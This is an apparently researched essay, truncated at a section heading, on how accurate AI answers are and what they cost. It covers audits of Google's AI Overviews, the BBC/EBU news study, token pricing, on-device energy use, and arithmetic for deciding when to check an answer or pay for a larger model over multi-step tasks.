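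One recommendation is for models to hedge when they are unsure instead of declining to answer. With "Probably 1986, but I'm not sure", the reader gets a useful answer and knows to check it. This works only if the model hedges more when it is less confident, because readers can't tell which answers to check if it hedges all of them.

### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

Many people now get answers from a large model without choosing to, because Google puts AI-written summaries called AI Overviews at the top of its search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how accurate they are. *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the newspaper's article, reports that on 4,326 searches made from SimpleQA questions, the overviews were right 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026. Google replaced Gemini 2 with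 Gemini 3 between those dates.

Oumi describes the procedure on its blog:

1. An automated browser entered each question into Google. If no overview appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, several times.
2. The software took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and collected the passages that its links pointed to.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview with SimpleQA's reference answer.
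4. HallOumi++, a model that Oumi built, checked whether the cited passages supported each sentence.

Only 39 percent of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported by their sources. The sources supported 67 percent of individual claims. An unsupported claim can still be true, so these figures measure how easily a reader can check an overview, not how often it is wrong. Oumi acknowledges that Google may also have used text it didn't cite. However, "correct" covers only the question asked, so an overview that gives the right date but adds a false aside still counts as correct.

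Although more of the overviews were correct, the share of correct overviews with incomplete support rose from 37 to 56 percent. As a result, the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54 to about 40 percent.

Both markers were AI models, which make mistakes, and Oumi has published little about how it checked them. People checked HallOumi on a sample of 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3 percent false negatives. Three percent of 25 is less than one overview, so Oumi presumably counted individual claims. Oumi says it also hand-checked the model that judged correctness, which produced the 91 percent figure, but it doesn't report the size or result of that check. It calls that model GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. Oumi analysed only overviews whose links all led to passages it could find, and it doesn't report how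 many that left. It also sells tools for building models like HallOumi, so it benefits from the attention.

Google's spokesperson said the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version are within about 3 percent of each other. This mostly answers the first objection, but Wei and colleagues put SimpleQA's error rate at around 3 percent, so up to a third of the overviews' apparent errors could be errors in the benchmark. The reply doesn't address the second objection, because the corrected version uses the same kind of question.

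Searching clearly reduces errors. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28 percent of the time without search, about three times the error rate of Google's AI Overviews, which use search. The improvement may be larger, because the overviews were probably running a less capable version of the model, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

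Some of the remaining errors come from the sources. An overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, and one of its sources was a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In other cases, search finds the right source but the model misreads it. Google found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's own list, which includes Yo-Yo Ma, but still reported no record of his induction.

### "Tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour

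The newspaper's most repeated claim is that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. TechSpot puts the number at more than 57 million. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, so 57 million is a tenth of its hourly searches.

This calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, but many don't. Oumi's software had to allow for missing overviews even with questions written to have an answer. The calculation also assumes that overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA's deliberately hard questions. Someone who types in the name of a shop or asks for the capital of France is much less likely to get a wrong answer.

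The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If, for illustration, one search in five showed an overview and 2 percent of those overviews were wrong, there would be 2.3 million wrong answers an hour, 4 percent of the published figure.

Ordinary searches can also be harder than SimpleQA, which leaves out facts that change. According to The Star, a data analyst asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read in the overview that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a news headline about it. The audit therefore can't give an hourly total of errors, or even a reliable error rate for everyday searches. The Decoder points out that the audit also didn't test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results.

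### What the broadcasters' 45 percent measures

A much higher figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of them.

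The 45 percent figure counts answers in which journalists found a significant problem with at least one of five things: accuracy, sourcing, separating opinion from fact, adding opinions, and giving enough context. It is not the share of answers that were false, though news reports can make it sound that way. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent of answers, and a correct answer could be counted just for a missing or wrong link. Accuracy problems, including altered quotations, affected 20 percent. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC also lists an inappropriate tone and refusals to answer among the errors to look for.

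Gemini accounts for much of the total. It had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, while the other three assistants averaged about 34 percent. The prompts also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few people ask for this, and it gives an assistant more chances to cite badly.

Google's overviews would do worse than this by a similar standard. Oumi found that they answered 9 percent of questions wrong, but the failure rate rose to 61 percent when it also counted answers that the sources didn't fully support.

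The broadcasters don't seem to have repeated the study in 2026. The nearest successor is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, for which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable. The recurring faults were outdated information, rules for one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied everywhere, and answers that occasionally changed from one day to the next.

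Another test suggests that chatbots can do better than search engines on questions about foreign propaganda. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, wrote 30 questions around false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia. The test covered six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Thirty questions are too few to rank the individual chatbots and search engines precisely.

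### Answers that a computer can check

The broadcasters' results varied greatly by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 14 percent of answers about where Elon Musk is from. Questions of interpretation were clearly harder, with such issues in 40 percent of answers about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator and 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Although the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake is a single number, 47 percent of answers about it had significant issues, probably because the toll kept changing.

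Frontier models are strongest on tasks where a computer can check the result. They write programs that pass their tests and research-level mathematical proofs that a proof checker accepts. During training, developers can automatically reward answers that pass the check and withhold the reward from plausible answers that fail it. After training, the software can try a problem repeatedly and keep whatever passes. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each attempt is independent, 44 attempts give a 99 percent chance of at least one success.

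Repeated attempts help much less when the question asks for someone's birthday. Forty-four attempts might produce 44 different dates, with nothing to show which is right. A person could check the date against a record, but the model has no record available while it is answering. Comparing the answers with each other is a weaker test because a model can repeat the same mistake. Gemini 3 Pro still got 9 percent of SimpleQA wrong when its answers were compared this way.

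Some errors disappear once a model can check its own steps. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, because it processes tokens and not letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one. Reasoning can't recover a fact the model never learned, and it may make a model less likely to decline to answer. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) treats this as a hypothesis with partial support, since training that rewards only the final answer may favour a plausible answer over "I don't know". If so, some of the training that makes frontier models good at mathematics also makes them less likely to say when they don't know something.

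### What has improved

News answers and search summaries have both become more accurate. In a like-for-like comparison of the BBC's own ratings, the share of news answers with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 percent between the first study, published in February 2025, and the second. The assistants didn't improve by declining more questions, since their refusal rate fell from 3 to 0.5 percent.

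Some of the newest models do better on expert questions answered from memory because they guess less. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis measured Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate at 38 points below Gemini 3's. Gemini 4 Carbon has since cut wrong answers to 5 percent of all questions.

Gemini 4 Carbon's result also suggests that the trade-off Yona and colleagues describe has become less severe. In their simulation, avoiding errors meant losing half of the correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon can't have lost half, because it still answers 59 percent of the questions correctly, and twice that would be more than 100 percent.

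## What does an answer cost on a device and in a data centre?

Developers pay for a hosted model by the token, at a higher rate for the text it writes than for the text it reads. These rates are the best available measure of what a hosted answer costs, though people who use an app built on the model rarely see them. The rates differ by a factor of 80 within OpenAI's range of models.

### The price of three jobs

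OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, the same as Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, has a standard price of $0.10 and $0.50, according to Yotta Labs (2026). OpenAI doesn't publish Luna's size, though OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* compares the previous version to the company's earlier "nano" models. Gemma 4 31B is small enough to run on a good desktop computer, and Doubleword's *Models & Pricing* lists a hosted version at $0.12 and $0.35.

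The table below applies these prices to three jobs. For the short answer, the model reads 100 tokens and writes 270, or about 200 words. The long answer adds 8,000 tokens of reasoning, which providers bill as written text even if the user never sees it.

The third job is a 100-step task, such as fixing a program. At every step the model rereads the full history so far. Suppose this history starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per step, of which the model writes 300. By the end, the model has written 30,000 tokens and read 5.45 million.

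| Model | Short answer | Long reasoning answer | Hundred-step task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.2 cents | 33 cents | $4.38 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.29 cents | 8.3 cents | $1.09 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.015 cents | 0.41 cents | $0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B, hosted | 0.011 cents | 0.29 cents | $0.66 |

The task would cost $44.80 on Astra if OpenAI charged the full rate for all that reading. But OpenAI stores the results of earlier reading (caching) and charges $0.40 per million tokens to reuse them. Doubleword appears to give no caching discount for Gemma 4 31B, which is why Gemma is cheaper than Luna for single answers but eight times as expensive for the long task. The calculation assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, but a weaker model may need more because it takes more steps or fails and has to start again.

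Customers pay less if they can wait for answers. Doubleword charges $0.05 and $0.08 for Qwen3.5-9B when the answers can be delayed, so one cent buys about 375 short answers.

Web search changes these comparisons. OpenAI charges one cent per search and also bills for the text that the search returns. If a search returns 8,000 tokens, a short answer costs about 8.6 cents with Astra and 1.1 cents with Luna. More than 90 percent of Luna's 1.1 cents is the search fee, so a free model would hardly make the lookup cheaper. Google Cloud includes 5,000 searches a month and then charges 1.4 cents each, without billing for the text they return. An on-device model that needs current information also needs a search service, which someone has to pay for.

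### Subscriptions and free tiers

Most people pay a flat monthly fee or nothing at all. ChatGPT's $100 and $200 Pro plans include Astra up to a message cap, according to Yotta Labs. At the developer price, $100 would buy about 8,600 short answers, 300 long reasoning answers or 23 tasks of 100 steps each. Someone who asks ten short questions a day would use about $3.50 worth of Astra a month. The actual cost is higher because chat services add their own instructions and the earlier conversation to each question. Even so, a light user pays mostly for access rather than computing.

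Free users get fairly capable models. OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Terra, its mid-range model at the time, in its work and coding products, according to *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. Google offers developers its Flash and Flash-Lite models free within limits. So for everyday questions, a phone model usually competes with a much larger model that is also free.

An app developer has more to gain. If a million users each ask for ten short answers a day, Luna would cost the developer about $1,450 a day and Astra $116,000. If the model runs on users' phones, the developer pays nothing per answer, and users pay for the electricity and hardware.

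### What the user pays for a local answer

The electricity for an answer on a device costs almost nothing. The two-valued Bonsai 27B uses about 0.4 percent of an iPhone's battery to write 270 tokens. For a battery that holds roughly 20 watt-hours, that is about 0.1 watt-hours from the wall, including charging losses. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand such answers costs 2 cents. A laptop that draws 40 watts and writes 26 tokens per second uses about the same energy per answer.

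Battery wear costs more than the electricity. Apple rates recent iPhone batteries for 1,000 full charges before they fall to 80 percent of their original capacity. At 0.4 percent of a charge per answer, that is 250,000 answers. If a replacement costs $120, each answer wears out about 0.05 cents' worth of battery, over three times the price of the same answer from Luna. Keeping the phone plugged in avoids most of this wear.

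How much of the device's price to count depends on why the person bought it. Suppose the model accounts for a tenth of a $1,000 phone that lasts three years, or for $400 of extra memory in a laptop that lasts four. In cents per short answer:

| Cost | 10 answers a day | 1,000 answers a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone: electricity | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Phone: battery wear | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Phone: share of price | 0.91 | 0.009 |
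| Laptop: electricity | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Laptop: extra memory | 2.7 | 0.027 |
| GPT-6 Luna, for comparison | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, for comparison | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Someone who buys extra memory to ask ten questions a day pays more than twice as much per answer as they would with Astra. At 1,000 questions a day, the laptop costs far less per answer than Astra but about twice as much as Luna. The phone's figure in the second column is mostly theoretical, since 1,000 answers would take seven hours and four full charges every day.

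A local answer is therefore nearly free only on a device that the person would have bought anyway. Even then, it saves only about 13 cents per thousand answers compared with Luna. The saving is larger for long tasks and for people who would otherwise pay to use a frontier model, provided the local model can do the task.

### The memory shortage

Memory, the part that local models need most, became much more expensive in 2026. In January, the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary working memory would rise by 55 to 60 percent in a single quarter. In February it raised the forecast to between 90 and 95 percent. Manufacturers had been prioritising memory for AI servers, which left less for phones and personal computers.

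If the price of the laptop's memory upgrade rose in line with the higher forecast, from $400 to about $770, each answer would cost 5.3 cents instead of 2.7, at ten answers a day. Shop prices don't follow contract prices exactly, and a phone maker may install less memory instead of raising the price, as Google did with the Pixel 11 Pro. Either way, the shortage favours smaller models on personal devices. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list the shortage as a limitation of their study and warn that sustained price increases could slow the arrival of larger local models.

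Data centres also pay more for memory, but one copy of a model there serves many people. Each phone needs its own copy, which takes up memory even when idle.

### Why sharing a chip saves energy

Because memory limits the speed of a model, a chip that answers one person spends most of its time waiting for data. A data centre can use that time. It processes the next token for many conversations together, which engineers call batching:

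1. The chip reads one block of parameters from memory.
2. It multiplies those parameters by the numbers for the current token in each of, say, 64 conversations.
3. It moves on to the next block, and after the last one it has produced 64 tokens from a single reading of the model.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the effect of batching, or processing several requests together, on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip. Qwen3-8B used 6,449 joules per query with one request at a time and 548 with 64 at a time, about a twelfth as much. The chip's power rose from 255 to 883 watts, so it must have been answering about 41 times as many queries per second. The increase is less than 64-fold because the chip still has to read each conversation's history separately. Across the three models they tested, batching increased accuracy per joule by a factor of 11 to 20.

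A personal device usually has only one request to work on. The researchers suggest that the device could batch requests from several apps, but they didn't test this.

### Is a Mac less efficient even without batching?

The B200 delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as the Apple M4 Max processor in the researchers' Mac when both ran the same models one request at a time. SambaNova's SN40L, another data-centre chip, delivered 6.5 to 7.4 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max on the two models it ran.

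The Mac's figures look doubtful, however. Dividing accuracy by the published accuracy per watt gives the power the researchers used, which for Qwen3-8B was about 350 watts for the M4 Max and 250 for the B200. Elsewhere in the paper, they list their machines' power as 145 to 1,000 watts, and only the Mac can be the one at 145. If it drew 145 watts, it would use about as much energy as the B200 for Qwen3-8B, and the advantage they attribute to data-centre hardware would disappear for that model.

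<br>

The case for batching holds even if the Mac's power figure is corrected. The published figures imply that Qwen3-8B uses about 15,000 joules per query on the Mac, 28 times as much as on a B200 with a batch of 64 requests. With the Mac's power corrected to 145 watts, it would still use about 11 times as much.

Phones use less energy per question than the Mac because their processors are built to save power. Qwen3-4B at 4 bits used about 350 joules per question on an iPhone 16 Pro and 840 on the Mac, if the Mac's reported power of 240 watts in that test is right. The phone used about 920 joules per correct answer, while the B200 used about 950 running Qwen3-8B with 64 requests at once. This comparison is rough because the phone ran a smaller, more compressed model on a different selection of questions, but it suggests that a phone needn't waste energy if its model is small enough.

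### Measurements from working services

Google measured the energy use of its chat service in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. That includes the processors that support the AI chips, machines kept idle in case demand rises, and cooling. The AI chips accounted for a little over half. The figure leaves out training, the network and the user's device. The median also doesn't show how much energy is used by the small share of prompts that need very long answers.

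A month later, *Energy use of AI inference*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), estimated a slightly higher median of 0.34 watt-hours per query for models with more than 200 billion parameters. The median rose to 4.32 watt-hours with 15 times as many tokens per query, as happens when a model reasons at length. The number of tokens can therefore affect energy use more than where the model runs. A phone generating 8,000 tokens of reasoning with the two-valued Bonsai would use about 2.4 watt-hours, ten times Google's figure for a typical prompt.

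Saad-Falcon and colleagues have since measured energy use on tasks with several steps. On GAIA, the test of assistant tasks that involve tools, one model used 2.0 watt-hours per query on a data-centre server and 4.4 on the Mac.

Even at household prices, Google's 0.24 watt-hours of electricity would cost 0.005 cents, less than half a percent of what Astra charges for a short answer. The rest of the price covers chips, buildings, staff, research and any profit, so lower electricity use explains little of why a small model is cheap.

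### The saving comes from the smaller model

Replacing Astra with the hosted Gemma 4 31B lowers the price of a short answer from 1.16 to 0.011 cents. Running a model of similar size on a laptop the user already owns saves at most another 0.009 cents. More than 99 percent of the saving therefore comes from choosing the smaller model rather than from running it locally.

These are prices, not costs, so they also reflect the profit each company wants to make. But the energy measurements support the same conclusion. The researchers simulated a service that divides requests between local and hosted models, and they attribute the savings mainly to smaller models rather than more efficient hardware. An on-device model can still be the better choice, but for most people the reason won't be the price per answer.

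### Privacy, delay and dependence

The clearest benefit of a local model is that the text stays on the device. Google uses what developers send through its free tier to improve its products, but not what they send through the paid tier. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says the company keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, with exceptions for some business customers. A person who asks a local model about a medical letter doesn't have to accept either condition. That protection holds only if the whole app works locally. An app can run its model on the phone and still upload the conversation for other purposes, and a web search sends at least the query to someone else.

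The same privacy makes misuse harder to stop. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that a hosting company can enforce rules against harassment or misinformation, but nobody monitors a model on a private computer. Such rules also affect ordinary users. Anthropic, for example, passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model.

A local model can start answering without waiting for a network or a busy server, which helps most with short jobs such as dictation. It usually takes longer to finish than a hosted model, especially if it reasons first. Hosting companies also sell extra speed; Anthropic, for example, offers a mode up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

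Only a local model works without an internet connection. A traveller on a plane can use one to translate a menu or shorten a report. Working offline is less of a benefit for questions about current events.

People who rely on a provider also have to accept its decisions about prices and access. The price of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon doubled on 1 December, to $4 and $20 per million tokens, when Google Cloud ended a promotion. According to Anthropic's notices, Fable 5 became unavailable and the company later restored access. A downloaded model keeps working on the same terms for as long as the device lasts. Hosting companies also retire open models, as Doubleword is doing with GPT-OSS-20B, but anyone with suitable hardware can keep running a copy. However, a copy that nobody updates will keep its faults and outdated facts.

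### Will free local models undercut frontier services?

Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, argued in January 2026 that on-device models are the biggest threat to data centres. He reasoned that there is less need to process everything centrally if a chip in the device can run a sufficiently capable model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues make a milder version of the argument, comparing the present to the shift from mainframes to personal computers. They note that this shift happened when personal computers became good enough for people's needs, not when they matched the mainframes.

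Businesses are already choosing cheaper models. A November report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies using Chinese models with downloadable weights. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report says companies choose these models for their low prices, easy customization and good performance, and calls the trend a security risk.

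Competition from cheap models seems to have lowered prices, but so far mainly at the bottom of the range. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by about 80 percent three weeks after launch, and that Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient systems. In September it halved the price again with GPT-6 Luna. That same month, however, it launched GPT-6 Astra at twice the price of its previous flagship, according to Yotta Labs, and Astra's successor is only a fifth cheaper.

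Much of this competition comes from open models that companies can rent from hosting firms, rather than from models on personal devices. For example, DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing* lists gpt-oss-120b at $0.10 and $0.70. These cheap hosted models compete with models on phones as well as with frontier models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the opposing case in a 2025 interview, calling the question of whether a model is open a "red herring". He argued that what matters is how good the model is, and that somebody still has to pay for the computers that run a large one. Amodei has an obvious interest in this being true, but Anthropic's sales support it up to a point. Its revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026),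 while small models were also improving.

The same filing shows how expensive that growth is. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit the quarter before, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes. Revenue grew by about 47 percent over the previous quarter, down from 144 percent. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so it needs demand to keep growing for years. These figures don't show that customers are leaving for local models.

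Both sides may be right about different requests. Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical work and the cheaper Opus 5.5 as a starting point for most everyday tasks. Someone who pays $4.38 for a hundred-step programming task is buying something a phone can't yet do reliably, so a free phone model has little effect on that sale. Shortening emails is much easier to move to the phone, but frontier companies already offer that free or as part of a subscription. Local models are a greater threat to subscriptions that people keep mainly for such simple requests, and companies don't publish how many of these subscriptions they have.

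## What follows from being right nine times in ten?

A short answer from even an expensive model costs about a cent, while acting on a wrong answer can cost many times that. Someone deciding whether 90 percent accuracy is good enough should therefore start with what a right answer is worth to them and what a wrong one would cost.

### When an unchecked answer pays

Suppose a model is right with probability p. A right answer is worth b to the user and acting on a wrong one costs c, both compared with not asking at all. If the user accepts every answer without checking, the average value of asking follows the same arithmetic as a test that penalizes wrong answers:

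p × b − (1 − p) × c

Asking pays if this is above zero, which happens when c ÷ b is less than p ÷ (1 − p).

| Accuracy | Largest loss that still pays, as a multiple of the benefit |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

Someone who asks a phone for an oven temperature saves perhaps 20 cents' worth of time if the answer is right. At 90 percent accuracy, asking is worthwhile on average as long as a wrong answer costs less than $1.80. If a wrong answer would ruin $5 of ingredients, the loss is 25 times the benefit, so the model has to be right more than 96 percent of the time for asking to be worthwhile.

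A model that sometimes declines to answer needs a slightly different rule. If declining causes no loss, the model is worth asking when the share of right answers times the benefit b exceeds the share of wrong answers times the loss c. On the expert questions of AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 67 percent and wrong on 24 percent, so it is worth asking only if the loss is less than 2.8 times the benefit. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on fewer questions, 59 percent, but wrong on only 5 percent, so the loss can be almost 12 times the benefit. The phone model LFM2.5-8B-A1B was right on 9 percent and wrong on 33 percent, so the loss has to be less than about a quarter of the benefit, which is true of hardly any question that hard.

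The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. If the estimate comes from a score of 90 percent on only 50 questions, the largest acceptable loss could be from 4 to 24 times the benefit. The estimate also goes out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that test results may no longer hold after a change to the model, its instructions or its tools. A phone update that compresses the model further would be such a change.

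The loss c is an average over all wrong answers, so a few disasters can dominate it. If 99 wrong answers in 100 cost 10 cents each and the other costs $500, the average is $5.10, although a user who had seen a dozen errors would probably guess 10 cents. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both complete 80 percent of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other has permanently deleted shared documents, so only the first is worth using unsupervised.

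### When checking pays

Suppose checking an answer costs k, mostly in time, and catches a share s of the errors. A caught error does no harm, so the average loss falls from (1 − p) × c to (1 − p) × (1 − s) × c. Checking therefore pays when

k < (1 − p) × s × c

If a model is right 90 percent of the time, each error costs $5 and a check catches 80 percent of errors, then checking an answer is worth up to 40 cents. For someone who values their time at $18 an hour, that is 80 seconds. At 99 percent accuracy, the same check is worth up to 4 cents, or 8 seconds. People therefore have less reason to check a better model, and the errors it still makes are more likely to get through.

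Checking answers can also make an unprofitable use profitable. If a right answer is worth 50 cents and a wrong one costs $5, an unchecked answer at 90 percent accuracy loses 5 cents on average. A 30-second check that costs 15 cents and catches 80 percent of errors turns that loss into an average gain of 20 cents.

Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish tools that assist a person from systems that act alone. They argue that programming assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. But the formula implies that if checking a fact takes as long as looking it up, the user gains nothing by asking the model first.

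Asking the same model for a second answer is a cheap way to check the first. In Kalai and colleagues' test, this check caught about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's errors but also lowered the model's share of right answers by ten percentage points. If we ignore the price of the second answer, the check is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

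If two models were each wrong on 10 percent of questions and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 1 percent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which copies of the same model tended to fail together, so the 1 percent figure doesn't apply to such copies. In the worst case, the copies make exactly the same errors, and the second catches none of the first one's mistakes.

### When the larger model is worth its price

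The average value of an unchecked answer can also be written as p × (b + c) − c. If a larger model has accuracy q and costs e more per answer, it is worth the price when

(q − p) × (b + c) > e

The benefit and the loss both count because each additional right answer replaces a wrong one, so the user gains b and avoids c.

Suppose a phone model answers 90 percent of some kind of question correctly and GPT-6.2 Astra answers 97 percent. A short answer from Astra costs about 1.1 cents more than one on the phone, so with a seven-point gain in accuracy, each additional right answer costs about 16 cents. Astra is worth the extra money if the benefit of a right answer plus the loss from a wrong one exceeds 16 cents, which is the value of about half a minute of the user's time at $18 an hour.

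| Gain in accuracy | Smallest b + c, short Astra answer | Smallest b + c, long Astra reasoning answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | $1.10 | $33 |
| 7 points | 16 cents | $4.70 |
| 20 points | 6 cents | $1.65 |

For short questions, saving one cent rarely justifies a noticeable loss of accuracy. The saving is worthwhile if both models do the job equally well, which is more likely when shortening an email than when recalling a fact. GPT-6 Luna costs less than the battery wear from running a model on the phone, so if it is at all more accurate, it is the better buy for someone who has a connection and doesn't mind sending the text.

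An app developer has different incentives, because the developer pays the daily bill for Astra while users bear most of the losses from errors such as a wrong oven temperature. The law sometimes makes the company that provides the chatbot bear the loss instead. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. As Rabanser and colleagues recount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

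### Errors over several steps

Booking a trip or fixing a program takes many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, all n of them succeed with probability pⁿ. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would therefore get all ten steps of a ten-step task right about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
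| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

To complete ten steps with 90 percent probability, a model must get each step right 98.95 percent of the time (the tenth root of 0.9). Dividing the acceptable failure rate by the number of steps gives a quick approximation, so a 10 percent failure rate over ten steps allows about 1 percent per step.

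Small gains in accuracy per step can therefore make a large difference to the length of task a model can finish. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent, it has an even chance of completing 693. A test of single steps would show this tenfold improvement as a gain of less than one percentage point.

By the same arithmetic, the gap between small and large models grows with the number of steps. Suppose a desktop-class model gets 97 percent of steps right and Astra gets 99 percent. That difference hardly matters for a single answer, but over 100 steps the desktop-class model succeeds 5 percent of the time and Astra 37 percent. Astra's price of $4.38 for such a task is then worth paying if finishing it rather than failing is worth more than about $14.

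Real steps are often not independent, so the true success rate can be higher or lower than pⁿ. If a model has to convert ten dates in the same format, it will probably get all ten right or all ten wrong, and the chance of complete success stays close to 90 percent. Correcting errors also raises the success rate. A model that makes an error on 10 percent of steps but corrects half of those errors does as well as one with 95 percent accuracy, and gets all ten steps right about 60 percent of the time.

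Steps can also become harder when they are part of a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with two openly available reasoning models on a task in which a program could check every step. Each model did the task at two lengths, one with twice as many steps, and Zhao compared its accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did worse on these steps when the task was longer. Much of the effect came from longer lists in the prompt, which the model had to search at each step. A step that succeeds 99 percent of the time in a short test may therefore succeed less often in a long task, so multiplying the short-test figure across all the steps could overestimate the chance of completing the task without an error.

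### Ord's half-life model

Real tasks don't come with a step count, so researchers often measure their length by the time a person needs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models' abilities, introduced this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The organisation gives models software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that skilled people have also done, then fits a curve of each model's success rate against the human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model is usually several times faster.

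Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the curves. If a model has the same risk of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. That amount is the 50 percent horizon, h, so the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t ÷ h. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. A model that can do a day's work half the time would do two days' work only 25 percent of the time, because it would have to succeed on both days.

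The formula also gives the task length for other success rates. For an 80 percent chance of success, the task must be about a third as long as the 50 percent horizon. For 90 percent it must be about a seventh as long, and for 99 percent about a seventieth. Each additional nine, as in 99.9 percent, divides the length by about ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. The formula gives 19 minutes for 80 percent success, and METR measured 15. It gives 9 minutes for 90 percent and 51 seconds for 99 percent.

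METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months. Ord calculated that at that rate, models would take about two years to go from 50 to 90 percent success on tasks of a given length, and about four years to go from 50 to 99 percent.

Ord called the evidence only suggestive and pointed out that a constant risk of failure didn't fit the results for people. The human testers succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. If their risk were constant, their success rate would be about 6 percent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 percent. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the figure may mix strong and weak testers.

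### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

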